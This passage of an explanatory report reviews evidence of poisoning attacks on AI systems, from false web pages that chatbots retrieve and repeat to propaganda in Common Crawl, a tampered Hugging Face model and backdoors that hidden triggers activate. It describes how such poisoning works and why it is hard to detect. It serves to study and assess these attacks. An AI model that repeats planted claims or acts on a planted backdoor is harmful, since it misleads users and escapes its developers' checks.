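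None of these accounts of Nightshade and Poison Fountain reports a measured effect on a commercial model. The cleanest measurement would compare the model with one trained the same way on the same data without the poison, which usually only the developer could do.

### False pages that chatbots look up

Many chatbots search the web, add text from relevant pages to the user's question, and have the model write an answer based on both. False information on a page can therefore change the answer without changing the model's parameters. News reports often call this data poisoning too, although it does not involve training.

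Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist invented everything on the page and ranked themselves first. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were repeating the claim. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through web search, not through training as the post's title implies, since developers do not normally retrain and release a large model within a day of a page being published.

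In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-generated claim that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traces the story partly to a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to repeat, and partly to the AI's mistakes in combining sources. The group had gained 46,000 followers since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

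DuckDuckGo used models from other companies to summarise search results, so the false story about Trump's death most likely also came through retrieval. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the story to "poisoned training or input data" without specifying which.

Simple checks can often show whether a model learned a claim in training or found it through web search. If the model repeats the claim with web search turned off and nothing about it in the prompt, the claim may come from training. If the model finished training before anyone published the claim, it must have come from somewhere else. The source affects the remedy, because the operator of a search tool can block a bad website immediately, while removing something a model has learned usually requires more training.

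### Evidence of poisoned training

The best-known public case involving a text generator is Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay. Hershkovitz (2026) recounts in *Data Poisoning Primer* that Twitter users fed it racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours of its launch it was producing similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but never explained what the vulnerability was, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from changes to the model.

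Hershkovitz presents Tay as one of four "real-world" cases. Two of the others are research demonstrations: the study of expired domains and Wikipedia, and an experiment on predicting doses of a blood thinner. The fourth is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites whose links appear more than 1,900 times across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that the network "successfully poisons AI training data" and that chatbots gave no warning when asked about its content. But the chatbots could also have found that content through a web search.

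*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examines the training data more directly. The number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly Common Crawl release contains roughly two billion pages, so even all 40,000 together would make up only 0.002% of one release. Their share of the text on a narrow subject, such as a particular claim about the war in Ukraine, could be much larger.

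The researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that anyone can download, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. They couldn't test Pravda's influence this way because most of its pages appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends. But the model reproduced a January 2023 article almost word for word. The article, by the Russian state broadcaster RT, made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

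This is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. It does not show that anyone published it to influence a language model, or that the model repeats the article's claims when asked an ordinary question.

A page in Common Crawl may also never reach a model. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. For articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China websites, the archive stored empty pages because the sites load article text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Press releases on the same network did not have this problem, and Llama reproduced one almost exactly.

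DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, and cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern. But that result concerns a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, while the effect of a disputed claim depends on the other training data about the same subject.

Other reports contain less evidence. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in poisoning large AI models, but its AI-generated summary does not name an affected model. Lakera, a security company, reports that instructions hidden in public code gave a DeepSeek model a backdoor, but the company bases this claim on the model's outputs, not on an examination of its training data.

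### Tampered public models

TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a report from Taiwan, describes a demonstration in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a computer security lecturer, poisoned a freely available model in an hour for less than $100. The demonstration shows that the attack is cheap, but it did not target anyone.

In May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, the site's top trending model came with a loading program that ran software for stealing information. The attacker had tampered with the loading program to run ordinary malware, and the theft did not depend on anything the model had learned.

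### A spam filter for comparison

Attempts to poison deployed classifiers are better documented than attempts to poison generative models. Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and the filter learns from these reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to mislead the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate.

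Bursztein does not say whether any of these attempts let more spam through. But criminals did try to poison a classifier in regular use, and its operator noticed. Spammers had a motive, since a weaker filter would deliver more of their messages. Google could see the false reports and compare each new version of the filter with the previous one.

Someone who poisons web pages to influence a language model may have to wait months for a developer to collect them, and may never learn whether the developer trained the model on them. If the aim is only to make chatbots repeat a false claim, publishing a page that chatbots find through web search can work within a day. This may be one reason confirmed attacks on the training data of generative models are rare.

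### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

Another possible reason is that attacks have gone undetected. Developers of leading commercial models generally keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search it for poison. Testing the finished model may not reveal an attack either, unless the tester happens to use the trigger. A developer who found an attack might prefer not to announce it.

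When outsiders are unlikely to detect a backdoor, their failure to find one is only weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor and that outsiders would discover an existing one 5% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. If they would discover an existing backdoor 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%.

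The lack of reports is stronger evidence for the absence of some attacks than of others. If poisoning made a popular chatbot write gibberish for everyone, people would notice within hours, so the lack of such reports is good evidence that no attack of this kind has succeeded. A small bias in product recommendations could go unnoticed for much longer, and users who did notice it would struggle to prove that someone had planted it.
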